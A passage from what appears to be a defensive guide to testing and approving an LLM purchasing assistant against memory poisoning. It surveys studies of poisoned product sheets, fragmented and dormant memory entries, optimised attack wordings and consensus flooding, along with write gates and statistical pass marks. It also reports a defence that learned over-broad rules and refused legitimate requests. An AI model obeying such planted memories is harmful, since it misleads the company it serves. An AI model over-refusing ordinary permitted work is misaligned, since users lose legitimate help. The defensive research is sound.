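| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Six genuine entries greatly reduced them, but retrieving more entries per request reversed part of that reduction. Increasing the number of attack requests from two to four made little difference.

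The evidence is too limited to support the researchers' inference that attacks would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. The agent chose entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, and the poisoned entries contained a second patient number that made them less similar to the victim's question. An attacker who writes entries closer to the question faces less competition from other records, and PoisonedRAG succeeded that way in a store of 2.7 million texts. The experiment also used only one pair of patients. Still, the purchasing team can, with little effort, add a few vetted examples for each kind of high-stakes task before release and keep the number of retrieved notes low.

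### Asking a model to score each entry

The same study tested a gate based on trust scores. A guard model judged whether each proposed entry was safe and relevant. Further checks compared the answer with the correct one, looked for dangerous code and searched for known poisoning phrases. The gate admitted entries that scored high enough, and their scores declined with age. The researchers sent 101 poisoned requests to two versions of the agent, each using a single model as both agent and guard.

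With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 proposed entries, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. None scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gate stored 82 of 151 proposed entries, 54 of them poisoned. Every stored entry received a score of 1.0.

The researchers recommend calibrating the threshold carefully. But no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones in the Gemini run, because they all had the same score. The later check at retrieval would not have removed any of them. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, since a deployed agent has no answer key to compare its answers with.

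Other model-based checks have also missed poisoned entries and flagged clean ones. When Dong and colleagues tried a general detection prompt on MINJA records from a medical dataset, it flagged 123 of 135 poisoned records but also 34 of 50 clean ones. In *MemMorph* (2026), a study of attacks that change which tools an agent uses, a separate model audited the memory for suspicious entries. The audit reduced attack success by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still worked on more than half of the tasks.

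### AM-Sentry and its effect on usefulness

AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, asks a model more specific questions and leaves much of the decision to fixed formulas. The researchers tested three write policies on five memory systems. Each system ran in turn on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the poisoned emails and calendar invitations. These are the results for attacks worded as descriptions:

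| Policy | How it decides | Poisoned entries stored |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | A model says whether the entry will be useful | About 80% with DeepSeek, 97% with GPT, nearly all with Gemini |
| Middle | A model gives four scores, and two formulas decide | 71% at best with GPT, 70–84% with Gemini, little change with DeepSeek |
| Strict | A model gives seven scores, formulas decide, and a second model looks for signs that the attack manipulated the first | 15% on average with these three models, 77% with Llama |

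The middle policy computes a usefulness score $U$ and a vulnerability score $V$:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o).$$

Here $u$ is the entry's future utility, $r$ the reliability of the information and $o$ the trustworthiness of its origin. The type score $t$ is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a fact. The gate stores the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

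Much of the policy's weakness comes from these numbers. A fact always has $V = 0$, even if it comes from a stranger. For an email from an untrusted sender, $o$ is 0.2, so an instruction scores 0.80 and fails, but a workflow scores 0.56 and passes. The gate also stores the note that the company prefers Supplier S if the model rates it as an essential preference of medium reliability from an untrusted source, which gives $U = 0.8$ and $V = 0.4$.

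The strict policy rejects an entry if the model scores its harmlessness below 0.6. Otherwise, it combines the other six scores and requires a total of at least 0.4. An entry with the worst possible source score can still reach 0.7 if its other scores are perfect, so the formula never rejects an entry for its source alone. Most of the protection must therefore come from the models' judgement, which would explain why the policy did so badly with Llama.

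The researchers also added a retrieval screen, in which a model rechecks each entry before the agent uses it. With the strict policy and the screen, attacks succeeded from start to finish less than 12% of the time with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, and 20% of the time with Llama. Without any defence, the average activation rate was about 60%.

To measure how much the checks impaired normal use, the researchers gave the agents 32 emails and calendar events from an invented working week, some of which changed earlier plans, and then tested recall and tool use. On the memory system A-Mem, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models under the strict policy or the screen. The lenient policy asked fewer questions, but with Llama it still rejected many legitimate entries. ExpeL, a memory system that stores records of past tasks, generally did worse as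 the policies became stricter.

A team could reasonably accept that loss, but a five-day test gives little evidence about an agent that relies on months of accumulated preferences. The researchers chose the weights by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

### Forcepoint's risk score

The security company Forcepoint has proposed a simpler gate with fixed rules. The gate, described in Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, adds 30 points for wording meant to shape future behaviour, 30 for an unfamiliar contact or vendor, 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payment details. The proposal also treats an unknown web page as a riskier source than an internal document, but gives no points for this. A high score leads to rejection, quarantine, a request for confirmation or an "untrusted" mark, though it isn't clear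 which score leads to which outcome.

A note with new bank details for an existing supplier, sent from an unfamiliar address, would score $30 + 40 + 20 = 90$. The note on Supplier S would probably score 20, for containing vendor information, because the vendor is familiar and the stored sentence doesn't contradict anything.

The only testing is a short demonstration program with one malicious web page, so there is no detection or false-alarm rate. The program adds 25 points for each of five signs, rather than using the proposal's point values, and blocks an entry at 50. It does this at retrieval, after the agent has saved the entry. An unconfirmed note that mentions a vendor would reach 50 from those two signs alone, which would make the program useless for a purchasing assistant. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that scoring makes poisoning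 harder but doesn't change how an agent treats an entry that gets through.

### Open harm, fragments and dormant entries

Whether a write gate can recognise poison depends partly on how much of the harm is visible in the proposed entry. *MemPoison* compares three levels of difficulty in 1,227 test cases. At the easiest level, a single entry is openly harmful, such as a false notice that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address. At the next level, the attacker spreads the claim over several entries. One says there are two services, another says the new one is faster, and another gives its address. At the hardest level, an entry does nothing until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a month-end financial report.

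The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's later behaviour matched the attacker's goal, averaged over ten models. The figures in brackets, calculated from these rates, give the share of the original harm that each defence prevented. They are the closest measure of detection that can be compared across all three levels.

| Defence | One openly harmful entry | Fragments | Dormant entry |
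|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at write time | 4.8% (89%) | 22.5% (56%) | 27.8% (64%) |
| Language model judging each write | 12.1% (73%) | 22.4% (57%) | 19.2% (75%) |
| Trust scoring from the health-records study | 8.4% (82%) | 29.8% (42%) | 37.0% (52%) |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% (4%) | 17.0% (67%) | 71.8% (6%) |
| Combined defences | 3.9% (91%) | 11.6% (77%) | 14.2% (82%) |

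On average, the write-time defences blocked 40.2% of the openly harmful entries. They blocked at most 52.8% of the dormant entries, because 47.2% got into memory, reached the model and caused the harm. They blocked at most 61.4% of the fragment cases, because in 38.6% the defences admitted the fragments but the agent did not retrieve them all together.

The researchers conclude that write-time checks have a structural blind spot for fragments and dormant entries. The evidence is stronger for fragments, because the language model judge prevented about the same share of harm from dormant entries as from openly harmful ones. A dormant entry can contain both its trigger and its action, such as an instruction to send every month-end report to an outside address. A judge that can identify the address as outside the company has enough information to flag the entry when it arrives.

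With fragments, a gate that examines each entry alone lacks that information. To show that the harm came from the combination, the researchers removed entries from the retrieved set and measured how far the response moved. If $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the effects of removing each of two entries and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the effect of removing both, their interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

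Suppose a removal has an effect of 1 if it restores the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the attack needs both fragments, removing either restores the answer, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If either fragment is enough on its own, only removing both restores the answer, so $\Omega = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The measured average was 0.176, which indicates that the fragments depended on each other.

That dependence also helps the defender, because blocking any one necessary fragment stops the attack. If a gate caught each of three necessary fragments 10% of the time, independently, it would stop $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, of the attacks. An attacker can plant spare copies to prevent this. A better gate would retrieve the entries most similar to the proposed one and have a model judge them together. It could also compare who wrote them and when, as Deshmukh and colleagues did at retrieval to find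 coordinated entries. Both checks require extra processing and will sometimes flag an employee who saves several related notes in an afternoon.

The combined defences in the table reduced accuracy on clean tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. A standard perplexity filter reduced it to 61.3% and still left the overall corruption rate at 58.6%. Poison from tool results and other agents caused more corruption than poison typed by users, so the purchasing team has reason to set stricter rules for the price-comparison service and the invoicing agent than for employees.

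### Comparing memories with each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares memories with one another when the agent retrieves them. The defence is based on the idea that a poisoned record may look harmless alone but will lead the agent to a different conclusion from its other memories. It prompts the model to explain how it would reason from each retrieved memory, taken separately, to an answer. It then reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations and measures how far each chain differs from the rest. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the agent proceeds without that memory.

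The defence also saves the rejected chain as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it matches one closely. This is meant to stop a bad decision from becoming an example for later tasks.

The paper's main result is that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%. The reduction was over 97% in tests of direct poisoning on a health-records agent, and over 60% for indirect attacks such as MINJA. The 60% figure is more relevant to the purchasing assistant, because its users share one memory. A-MemGuard also had the highest accuracy on harmless tasks among the defences compared.

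The consensus check assumes that most of the retrieved memories are sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. If three of the five notes the purchasing assistant retrieves are forged, the check might reject the two genuine ones. With a single note there is nothing to compare, so *MemForm* had to skip the check in such cases. *When Agents Remember Too Much* adds that the method doesn't suit memories made up of separate facts, because a delivery address and a chair's price don't lead to comparable chains of reasoning.

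The extra model calls also take time. *MIND* (2026) presents a lighter filter that ran 70.4% faster than A-MemGuard on a question-answering dataset. By one measure, attacks still succeeded 33.9% of the time with this filter, compared with 72.8% without a defence.

### Defences that learn their own rules

A-MemGuard's lessons also raise the question of who may change the gate's rules. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested SED, a defence that analyses successful attacks and writes rules to prevent similar ones. They planted a hidden instruction that led an agent to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED identified the action as harmful, but it sometimes wrote a rule against adding anyone to any channel.

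After one such attack, the agent's success on legitimate membership and invitation requests fell from 50 of 50 to 18 of 50, or 36%. All ten runs refused at least one legitimate request. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the defence still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials, so a team that measured only blocked attacks would have seen a perfect result. As the agent handled more harmless requests, its success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

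The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b often did, while GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted. Even without an attacker, SED sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, as harmful and learned restrictive rules from them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

They then added a check on each new rule. A model generates eight legitimate requests of the same type as the attack, and the check tests whether the rule would block them. It also tests whether the rule restricts an action without considering who asked for it. If a rule is too broad, SED has up to two attempts to narrow it, and the narrower version must still detect the attack. In a second set of runs with Nemotron, the check raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%, while showing SED a matching harmless example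 raised it to 82%. With gpt-oss-120b, the harmless example raised success from 44% to 72%, and the check raised it to 60%.

Some refusals remained even when the rule correctly allowed requests from the user, because the agent applied it too cautiously. A purchasing team would do better to let its gate propose new rules but not adopt them by itself. Before approving a rule, the team can test it on a fixed set of ordinary notes and count how many the gate would refuse. Noor and Jiang tested only SED, but A-MemGuard's lesson store could plausibly fail in the same way if the consensus check rejects a genuine memory.

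### The Supplier S note in a sample gate

A gate for the purchasing assistant could combine labels, limits on who may set company preferences, and human review of a small share of notes. For example, after comparing printers, the assistant might propose the note "The company prefers Supplier S".

| Check | Result for the proposed note |
|---|---|
| Which sources were in the context? | The employee's request and three suppliers' pages, including the altered product sheet |
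| What is the lowest trust level among them? | Outside content |
| What type of entry is it? | A standing preference |
| Who may set such a preference? | The purchasing department |
| Did that department write or approve it? | No |
| Does it conflict or combine with related notes? | No related notes found |
| Decision | Hold for the purchasing department |

The software fills in the sources and looks up who has authority. A model classifies the note and compares it with related notes. The assistant can't retrieve the note while it is on hold. The purchasing department sees that nobody there expressed this preference, so it rejects the note and reports the product sheet.

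If one in ten proposed notes is a preference or a rule, the department has 20 a day to review, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes each. Holding every note from a session with a supplier's page would mean reviewing 160 a day, which takes more than five hours. Holding only preferences and rules is manageable, but it relies on the model to recognise a preference. The team therefore has to test the gate on differently worded preferences and on genuine notes, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

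The assistant might also have phrased the note as "Supplier S offered the best value for printers". The gate would probably classify this as a fact about a past comparison, mark it untrusted, and store it with an expiry date. No payment could rely on the note, but it could still lead the assistant to recommend Supplier S for chairs three weeks later. The company could prevent that by excluding untrusted notes whenever the assistant ranks suppliers, but the assistant would then also ignore accurate notes from the same sessions, such as a record of a supplier's late deliveries.

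## Testing the assembled agent before release

Suppose the write gate stores the note that Supplier S offered the best value for printers. Whether the note changes the later chair recommendation depends on the rest of the assistant. The memory system may reword the note, the search may not return it, and the model may ignore it. Testing the gate, the index and the model separately can't show whether the recommendation will change, so the team also has to run the whole assistant over many sessions.

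### How the parts interact

A model that resists poisoning with one memory system may not resist it with another. *MemoryDojo* tested the same poisoned texts on several models. With the memory system Letta, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attacker's goal in 46% of later sessions and GPT-5.4-mini in 5%. With Memora, another memory system, Luna did so in 30% and mini in 49%.

A harmless entry can also bring a poisoned one into the context. Memora stores short facts and links them to records of the sessions they came from. In one test, the search returned a harmless fact but not the poisoned record it linked to. Memora then added that record to the context, so a reviewer who read only the search results would have missed it. In a banking test with the memory system Graphiti, the store contained the poison word for word, but the search returned only extracted facts that left it out.

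The software around the model matters too. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs with the agent framework OpenClaw and 12.6% with another framework, Nanobot. Part of this gap may come from running OpenClaw at its lowest reasoning level. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found a related effect on ordinary performance, where the information agents had about a task affected their scores more than which model they ran on.

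### A test that spans sessions

The team copies the approved snapshot into a test environment whose tools can't place orders or contact outsiders. It then prepares harmless test entries. Each entry contains a code that identifies its route, like the nonsense words in the inventory check, but also has a visible effect. For instance, one might ask the assistant to put "HERON-47" in the comment field of furniture orders.

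The test has six steps:

1. Plant the entry through its real route. A product sheet goes through the document pipeline and an email through the mail server, so that the entry meets every check it would meet after release.
2. End the session and search the memory. Record whether it contains the entry word for word, reworded, in part or not at all.
3. Run about 20 unrelated sessions, and let the assistant write, merge and delete notes as usual. If notes expire after 14 days, advance the test system's clock.
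4. Start new sessions with tasks that should retrieve the entry and some that shouldn't. Log everything that reaches the context, including linked records and files that load automatically.
5. Check with ordinary software whether the code appears in a tool call or an answer.
6. Restore the snapshot and repeat the same tasks with the same source documents, but without the planted text.

The last step is a clean run of the agent without the planted entry. A planted code should never appear in the output of this run. For a planted preference, the clean run measures how often the agent shows that preference anyway, which gives a baseline for comparison.

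The team can then sort the planted entries into the four outcomes that *MemPoison* uses: blocked at the gate, stored but not retrieved, retrieved but did not cause the behaviour, and retrieved and caused it. Counterfactual replay distinguishes the last two. An entry that the assistant stored but did not retrieve still counts as a weakness.

Codes are useful for tracing routes but can give a misleading estimate of how often attacks succeed. A model may store a request for a harmless code more readily than an instruction to leak data, and such instructions were among the hardest types to plant in *Hidden in Memory*. The team therefore also needs test entries with realistic goals and fake targets. *MemoryDojo* used goals such as sending a particular email, recommending a hotel and transferring \$10 to a fixed account.

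### MemoryDojo's results

Older benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure an attack only in the session that contains it. MPBench, from Dash and colleagues, adds a later session, and *MemoryDojo* follows the agent through a sequence of sessions.

The benchmark has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. In 93 of them, all tasks come from one area (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after loading about 48 old conversations into memory. The attacker's text arrives in one tool result, normally during the first task.

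The researchers tested five memory systems, first with ordinary poisoned texts and then with optimised ones. To optimise a text, they gave a language model a description of the memory system and had it try wordings in a separate simulated environment, then revise them after seeing where they failed. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences from a single area, with ordinary wording first and optimised wording second in each cell.

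| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the session with the poison | Later sessions in which it succeeded | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 25.3% → 19.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 23.1% → 4.3% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta (several layers of memory) | 24.2% → 25.8% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
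| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 21.0% → 9.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora (facts linked to session records) | 23.1% → 24.7% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have ranked the attacks wrongly for A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, because the optimised texts did less harm than the ordinary ones in that session but more harm later. With A-MEM, the optimised texts lowered the attack's success rate from 25% to 19% in the first session but more than doubled it in later sessions.

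Recording storage, retrieval and action separately shows which stage made an attack more successful. Four of the systems stored more than 95% of the poisoned texts with either wording, so storage explains little of the increase. With Letta, optimising the wording raised the share of later sessions that retrieved the poison only from 65% to 72%. Among the sessions that retrieved it, the share in which the agent acted on it rose much more, from 24% to 64%.

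The poison also spread within the memory, into new or rewritten entries that the attacker never planted. With A-MEM, 40% of the sessions that retrieved ordinary poison also retrieved at least one of these copies, compared with 63% for optimised poison. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like established practice. Their experiment may understate the spread for some agents, because it did not save retrieved memories again at the end of each session.

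Mixing the task areas made the attacks less effective, but they still affected tasks outside the area the attacker chose. Letta agents carried out the attacker's goal in 38% of later tasks in that area and 6% in the others. The success rate declined over later sessions in four of the systems, but with Letta it stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta keeps a block of core memory in every context.

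Filling the memory beforehand changed the ranking. Letta had the highest rate of later success in the mixed sequences, 14.3%, but this fell to zero after the agent had loaded the old conversations. Memora's rate fell only from 8.4% to 5.3%, and 45% of its runs still had at least one later success. A team that tested only with an empty memory could have rejected Letta, the system that did best with a full one. But the researchers optimised the texts on agents that started with no memories, so an attacker who practised on a full memory might do better against Letta.

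The timing of the attack also mattered. When the researchers planted the poison halfway through single-area sequences, later success fell from 46% to 7% with Letta but rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0. The researchers did not test defences, so the study's rates are for agents without a write gate. They also did not test several poisoned texts in one sequence.

### Lasting changes that cause no immediate harm

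HarnessRisk tests whether an attack leaves a lasting change in the agent's memory, settings or extensions. Its 128 cases cover six stages of an agent's operation, from configuration to recovery after an attack. In each case, the agent receives three messages from its owner and comes across a poisoned file, message or record while working. Bai and colleagues ran every case three times on 14 combinations of model and framework.

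Attacks left a lasting change in 4.0% to 23.9% of runs, and these rates did not always track the rates of immediate harm. GLM-5.2 on Nanobot had the lowest attack success rate, 12.6%, but 18.8% of its runs left a lasting change. The same model on HERMES had a higher attack success rate, 23.8%, but only 4.0% of its runs left a lasting change. A team that recorded only immediate harm would choose Nanobot without learning that attacks there caused lasting changes more often.

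Some failures developed over several messages: the agent first recognised a file as untrusted, then stored its content without checking after the owner described it as approved. An employee could cause the same failure in the purchasing assistant by pasting in a supplier's claim and calling it company policy. The release test should therefore include sessions in which an honest user mistakenly vouches for the planted text. In the recovery cases, agents often identified a contaminated memory or setting and then left it in place.

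HarnessRisk complements *MemoryDojo* but can't replace it. All three messages belong to one session, and the software restores the original state before the next run, so the test can show that poison reached lasting storage but not what the poison did afterwards. The language model that judged the runs agreed with human reviewers on lasting changes in only 84.3% of sampled cases, so differences of a few points between configurations mean little.

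### What a clean result proves

Suppose the team runs 300 independent tests and the assistant never carries out the planted goal. The true failure rate may still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out how high it could be for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound

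$$p_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 300$, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. A common shortcut, $3/n$, gives 1%.

This bound applies to the mix of tests as a whole. The purchasing assistant's inventory lists 11 routes, so 300 tests allow about 27 per route, and 27 clean tests give an upper bound of about 10.5% for that route. If none of the 300 tests involved a month-end report, they provide no bound for poison that activates only when the agent prepares one.

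*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The assistant passed the team's 300 tests, but the 1% bound is about the wider population and holds only if the tests are a fair sample of it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. An attacker will also look for wordings and requests that the team left out, rather than choosing at random.

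A 1% failure rate may be too high. If each of 100 independent attacks had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

### Why repeated runs add little

Running one scenario 300 times doesn't give 300 independent tests. Suppose the assistant always fails in 2% of scenarios and never in the others. The chance of missing the problem depends on how the team divides its 300 runs:

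| Test design | Chance of a completely clean result |
|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, one run each | 0.2% |
| 30 scenarios, ten runs each | 55% |
| One scenario, 300 runs | 98% |

Milletarì and Kundu give a general formula. If the team tests $M$ scenarios $N$ times each, the variance of the average result is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

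where $\rho$ is the true rate in a scenario, $E$ the average over scenarios and $\tau^2$ the variance of $\rho$ between scenarios. Increasing $N$ reduces only the second term. Increasing $M$ reduces both.

Repeated runs often agree. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 83 tasks in no run, 10 in every run, and 35 in only some runs. A few repeats are still worthwhile because a single run can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts, and taking the majority of three reduced this to 5%. The purchasing team could run each scenario three times, count the three runs as one test, and record a failure if any of them fails.

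The upper bound implied by *MemoryDojo*'s zero for Letta depends heavily on which unit is counted. The 31 sequences with a filled memory, each tested with four attack goals, gave 124 runs with 2,596 later sessions. The upper bound is 0.12% if every session is treated as independent, 2.4% if every run is, and 9.2% if every sequence is. The last figure is the most defensible, but even the sequences share many tasks, and the attacks used only one wording for each goal. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) calls counting related tests as independent the "pseudo-replication trap" and gives the example of counting four models on three tasks as twelve independent tests.

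The value of a clean result also depends on how well the test detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a medical trial reporting "no events" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the team's checks catch only 80% of harmful actions, 300 clean tests give a bound of about 1.2% instead of 1%. Many tests may also end before the agent can do harm. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), 35–49% of tasks failed before unsafe behaviour was possible, typically because of navigation, login or tool errors. If 40% of the 300 tests ended this way, the other 180 would give a bound of about 1.7%.

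### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark should depend on the worst action that the assistant's permissions allow. Once the team has chosen a maximum failure rate $p_0$, the number of clean tests it needs is

$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

Suppose the company expects 100 poisoning attempts a year and will accept an average loss of \$2,000 a year from them. If the worst outcome is a poor recommendation that costs \$200, the company can tolerate a 10% failure rate, and 29 clean tests are enough. If the assistant can send \$40,000 to the wrong account, the failure rate has to stay below 0.05%, and showing that takes 5,990 clean tests.

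Few teams could write that many independent scenarios. It would be easier to rely on the approved-list check for payments, which doesn't depend on what is in memory. The team would still have to test that check, but it could base the pass mark for poisoned memory on the less harmful actions that remain. The number of attempts is also only a guess, and an attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly, so for an action that could seriously harm the company, the team should base the mark on the damage a single successful attack would do.

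The team should set the maximum acceptable failure rate and the number of tests before it sees any results. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the agent must have no failures in 299 tests or at most one in 473. If the team sees a failure in the first 299 and only then decides to continue to 473, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Testing against attackers who know the defences

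In the final tests, someone who fully understands the write gate, memory system and retrieval settings should attack the agent. The optimisation in *MemoryDojo* is a useful model. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether the poison failed to be stored, retrieved or acted on, and then revises the text. *MemoryDojo* kept the practice tasks and tools separate from the benchmark, so the gains in the final results came from wordings that also worked on unfamiliar tasks.

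*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. It reports consistent gains over earlier attacks in tests covering three agent frameworks, four memory mechanisms and eight defences.

A purchasing team should report how many attempts its attacker had, since ten attempts are a much weaker test than a thousand. It should also ask for several different attacks, because testing one optimised wording on 300 tasks shows only how the assistant handles that wording.

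### Measuring lost usefulness

An assistant that stores nothing would pass every poisoning test, so passing should also require a minimum score on ordinary tasks. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measured performance on such tasks with realistic requests that the agent could complete with its tools and that had only one correct course of action. Adding safety rules lowered the average score by 5%. The purchasing team can write memory tasks that meet the same criteria, such as one in which an employee gives a delivery address in session 2 and the assistant needs it in session 15.

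Task completion alone may not reveal damage to the memory. When a sequence used a filled memory, *MemoryDojo* ended it by asking the agent about the old conversations. Poisoning made the answers less accurate with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, even though the agents completed nearly as many tasks as before.

The team should use the same tasks with and without the defences, because this makes small losses in performance easier to detect. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, two versions of an agent each made 512 runs on the same 128 tasks. Chance variation in the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 1.44 percentage points. Treating all the runs as independent would have given a figure of about 2.5 points, enough to hide a real loss of three or four points.

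### How testing mistakes appear in the results

Before relying on a clean result, the team should run the test with the write gate switched off. If the codes still never appear in later orders, the test probably can't detect a failure. Other mistakes leave recognisable patterns:

| Mistake | What the results look like |
|---|---|
| The later task runs in the session that contains the poison | The assistant carries out the goal, but the retrieval log contains no poisoned entry |
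| The team doesn't restore the snapshot between runs | Codes from earlier tests appear in the clean run |
| The test memory holds only a few notes | Nearly every task retrieves the test entry, including unrelated tasks |
| The team writes test entries straight into the store | All the entries are in memory, but the gate's log has no decision on them |
| Tasks break down before the assistant can do harm | Harmful actions are rare, and task completion is low even in the clean run |
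| The gate refuses too much | The memory contains no test entries and few genuine notes |
| The team counts repeats as separate tests | The total is large, but most scenarios have the same result in every run |
| The attacker had no chance to practise | Known attacks fail, but the success rate jumps after a few rounds of revision |
| The provider changes the model during testing | Results of the clean run shift partway through |

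### When to test again

The results apply only to the configuration tested, so the team should repeat the test after any change to the model, the embedding model, the memory software, the write rules, the retrieval settings or the tools. This includes a change to a newer or stronger model, as the opposite results for Letta and Memora show. Memory growth can matter as much as a software change, so the team should also test copies filled with the number of notes it expects after several months.

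Running a small, fixed set of scenarios every night can reveal large unannounced changes in a hosted model. With 30 independent scenarios, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 96% if the failure rate has risen to 10%, but only 26% if it has risen to 1%. The full test is therefore still necessary even when the nightly run shows no failures.

The full test also needs new scenarios each time. Once developers have changed the gate to handle the scenarios that failed, the assistant may pass all 300 and still fail on similar ones. The old scenarios can still show whether a fixed problem has returned, but only new ones can support another 1% bound.

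## Approving the release and keeping the records

The purchasing assistant has passed its 300 tests, and the company now has to decide whether to release it. The tests put an upper bound on the failure rate, but whether that rate is acceptable is a business decision. One person has to be responsible for that decision and for thousands of unread chunks and notes.

### Who approves what

ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian cyber security agency wrote with five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that an organisation's policies define who owns the risk of an agent and who is legally accountable for it. For the purchasing assistant, the company could divide the decisions like this:

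| Role | Who holds it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Source owner | A named employee for each source, such as the catalogue manager for supplier files | Whether the source belongs in the index, and who may add to it |
| Fact approver | The department that keeps the matching record, such as accounts for bank details | Whether a high-stakes fact is correct |
| Instruction approver | The head of purchasing | Whether the company wants the assistant to follow a buying rule |
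| Security reviewer | Someone outside the development team | Whether the scans and tests are complete, with the power to stop the release |
| Risk owner | The finance director | Whether the company accepts the remaining risk |

Facts and instructions need different approvers because facts can be checked against records, whereas instructions are choices that require authority. For example, the accounts department can check a supplier's bank details against its own records, but only someone with authority over purchasing can decide that the assistant should put Supplier S first. The wording of an entry is a poor guide to which kind it is. "Supplier S is the approved vendor for office furniture" reads like a fact but tells the assistant which supplier to choose. One practical test is whether an employee would need permission to tell colleagues the same thing. An employee would need it to name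 an approved vendor, but not to pass on a chair's list price.

OWASP argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials and execution paths. The company can apply this to instructions by requiring the sign-off it already uses for program code.

The person who adds a document should not be its only approver. With a second approver, an attacker who takes over that person's account also has to steal another login or deceive another person. In *The Misattribution Gap*, the attacker needed only permission to upload a file. Honest employees need the check too, because someone who believed a supplier's claim when uploading it will probably still believe it when approving it. But the second approver has to consult something other than the document, because two employees who read the same false product sheet could agree on the same mistake, as the three language models did in the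 TriShieldRAG tests.

ASD's ACSC suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve them when the stakes are high. But agents that read the same memory don't give independent approvals, so a purchase based on an untrusted note should go to an employee for approval even if the stakes are moderate.

The finance director is a better risk owner than the lead developer, who is under pressure to meet the launch date. The statement the director signs should be specific enough to weigh. For example, it could say that the tests do not rule out a failure rate of up to 10.5% on any one write route, and that the worst likely result is a poor recommendation costing \$200. "Residual risk: low" is too vague.

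### The release record

A release record lists what the company approved, the evidence for approving it and how long the approval lasts. The record below is for the fictional company, and its results are invented. Before vetting, the index had 40,000 chunks and the pilot's memory had 3,240 notes.

| Item | Entry for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Hashes of 38,791 chunks and 3,000 notes; versions of the parser, embedding model, language model and search settings |
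| Source list | 120 sources, each with an owner and a list of people who can change it; 11 write routes |
| Provenance coverage | 38,800 of 40,000 chunks (97%) and 3,000 of 3,240 notes (93%) had a known source; the company left out the rest |
| Scan results | 392 flagged chunks: reviewers cleared 371, removed 9 and kept 12 as exceptions |
| Exceptions | 12 scanned contract pages whose extracted text differs from the visible text; the legal department will replace them within 30 days |
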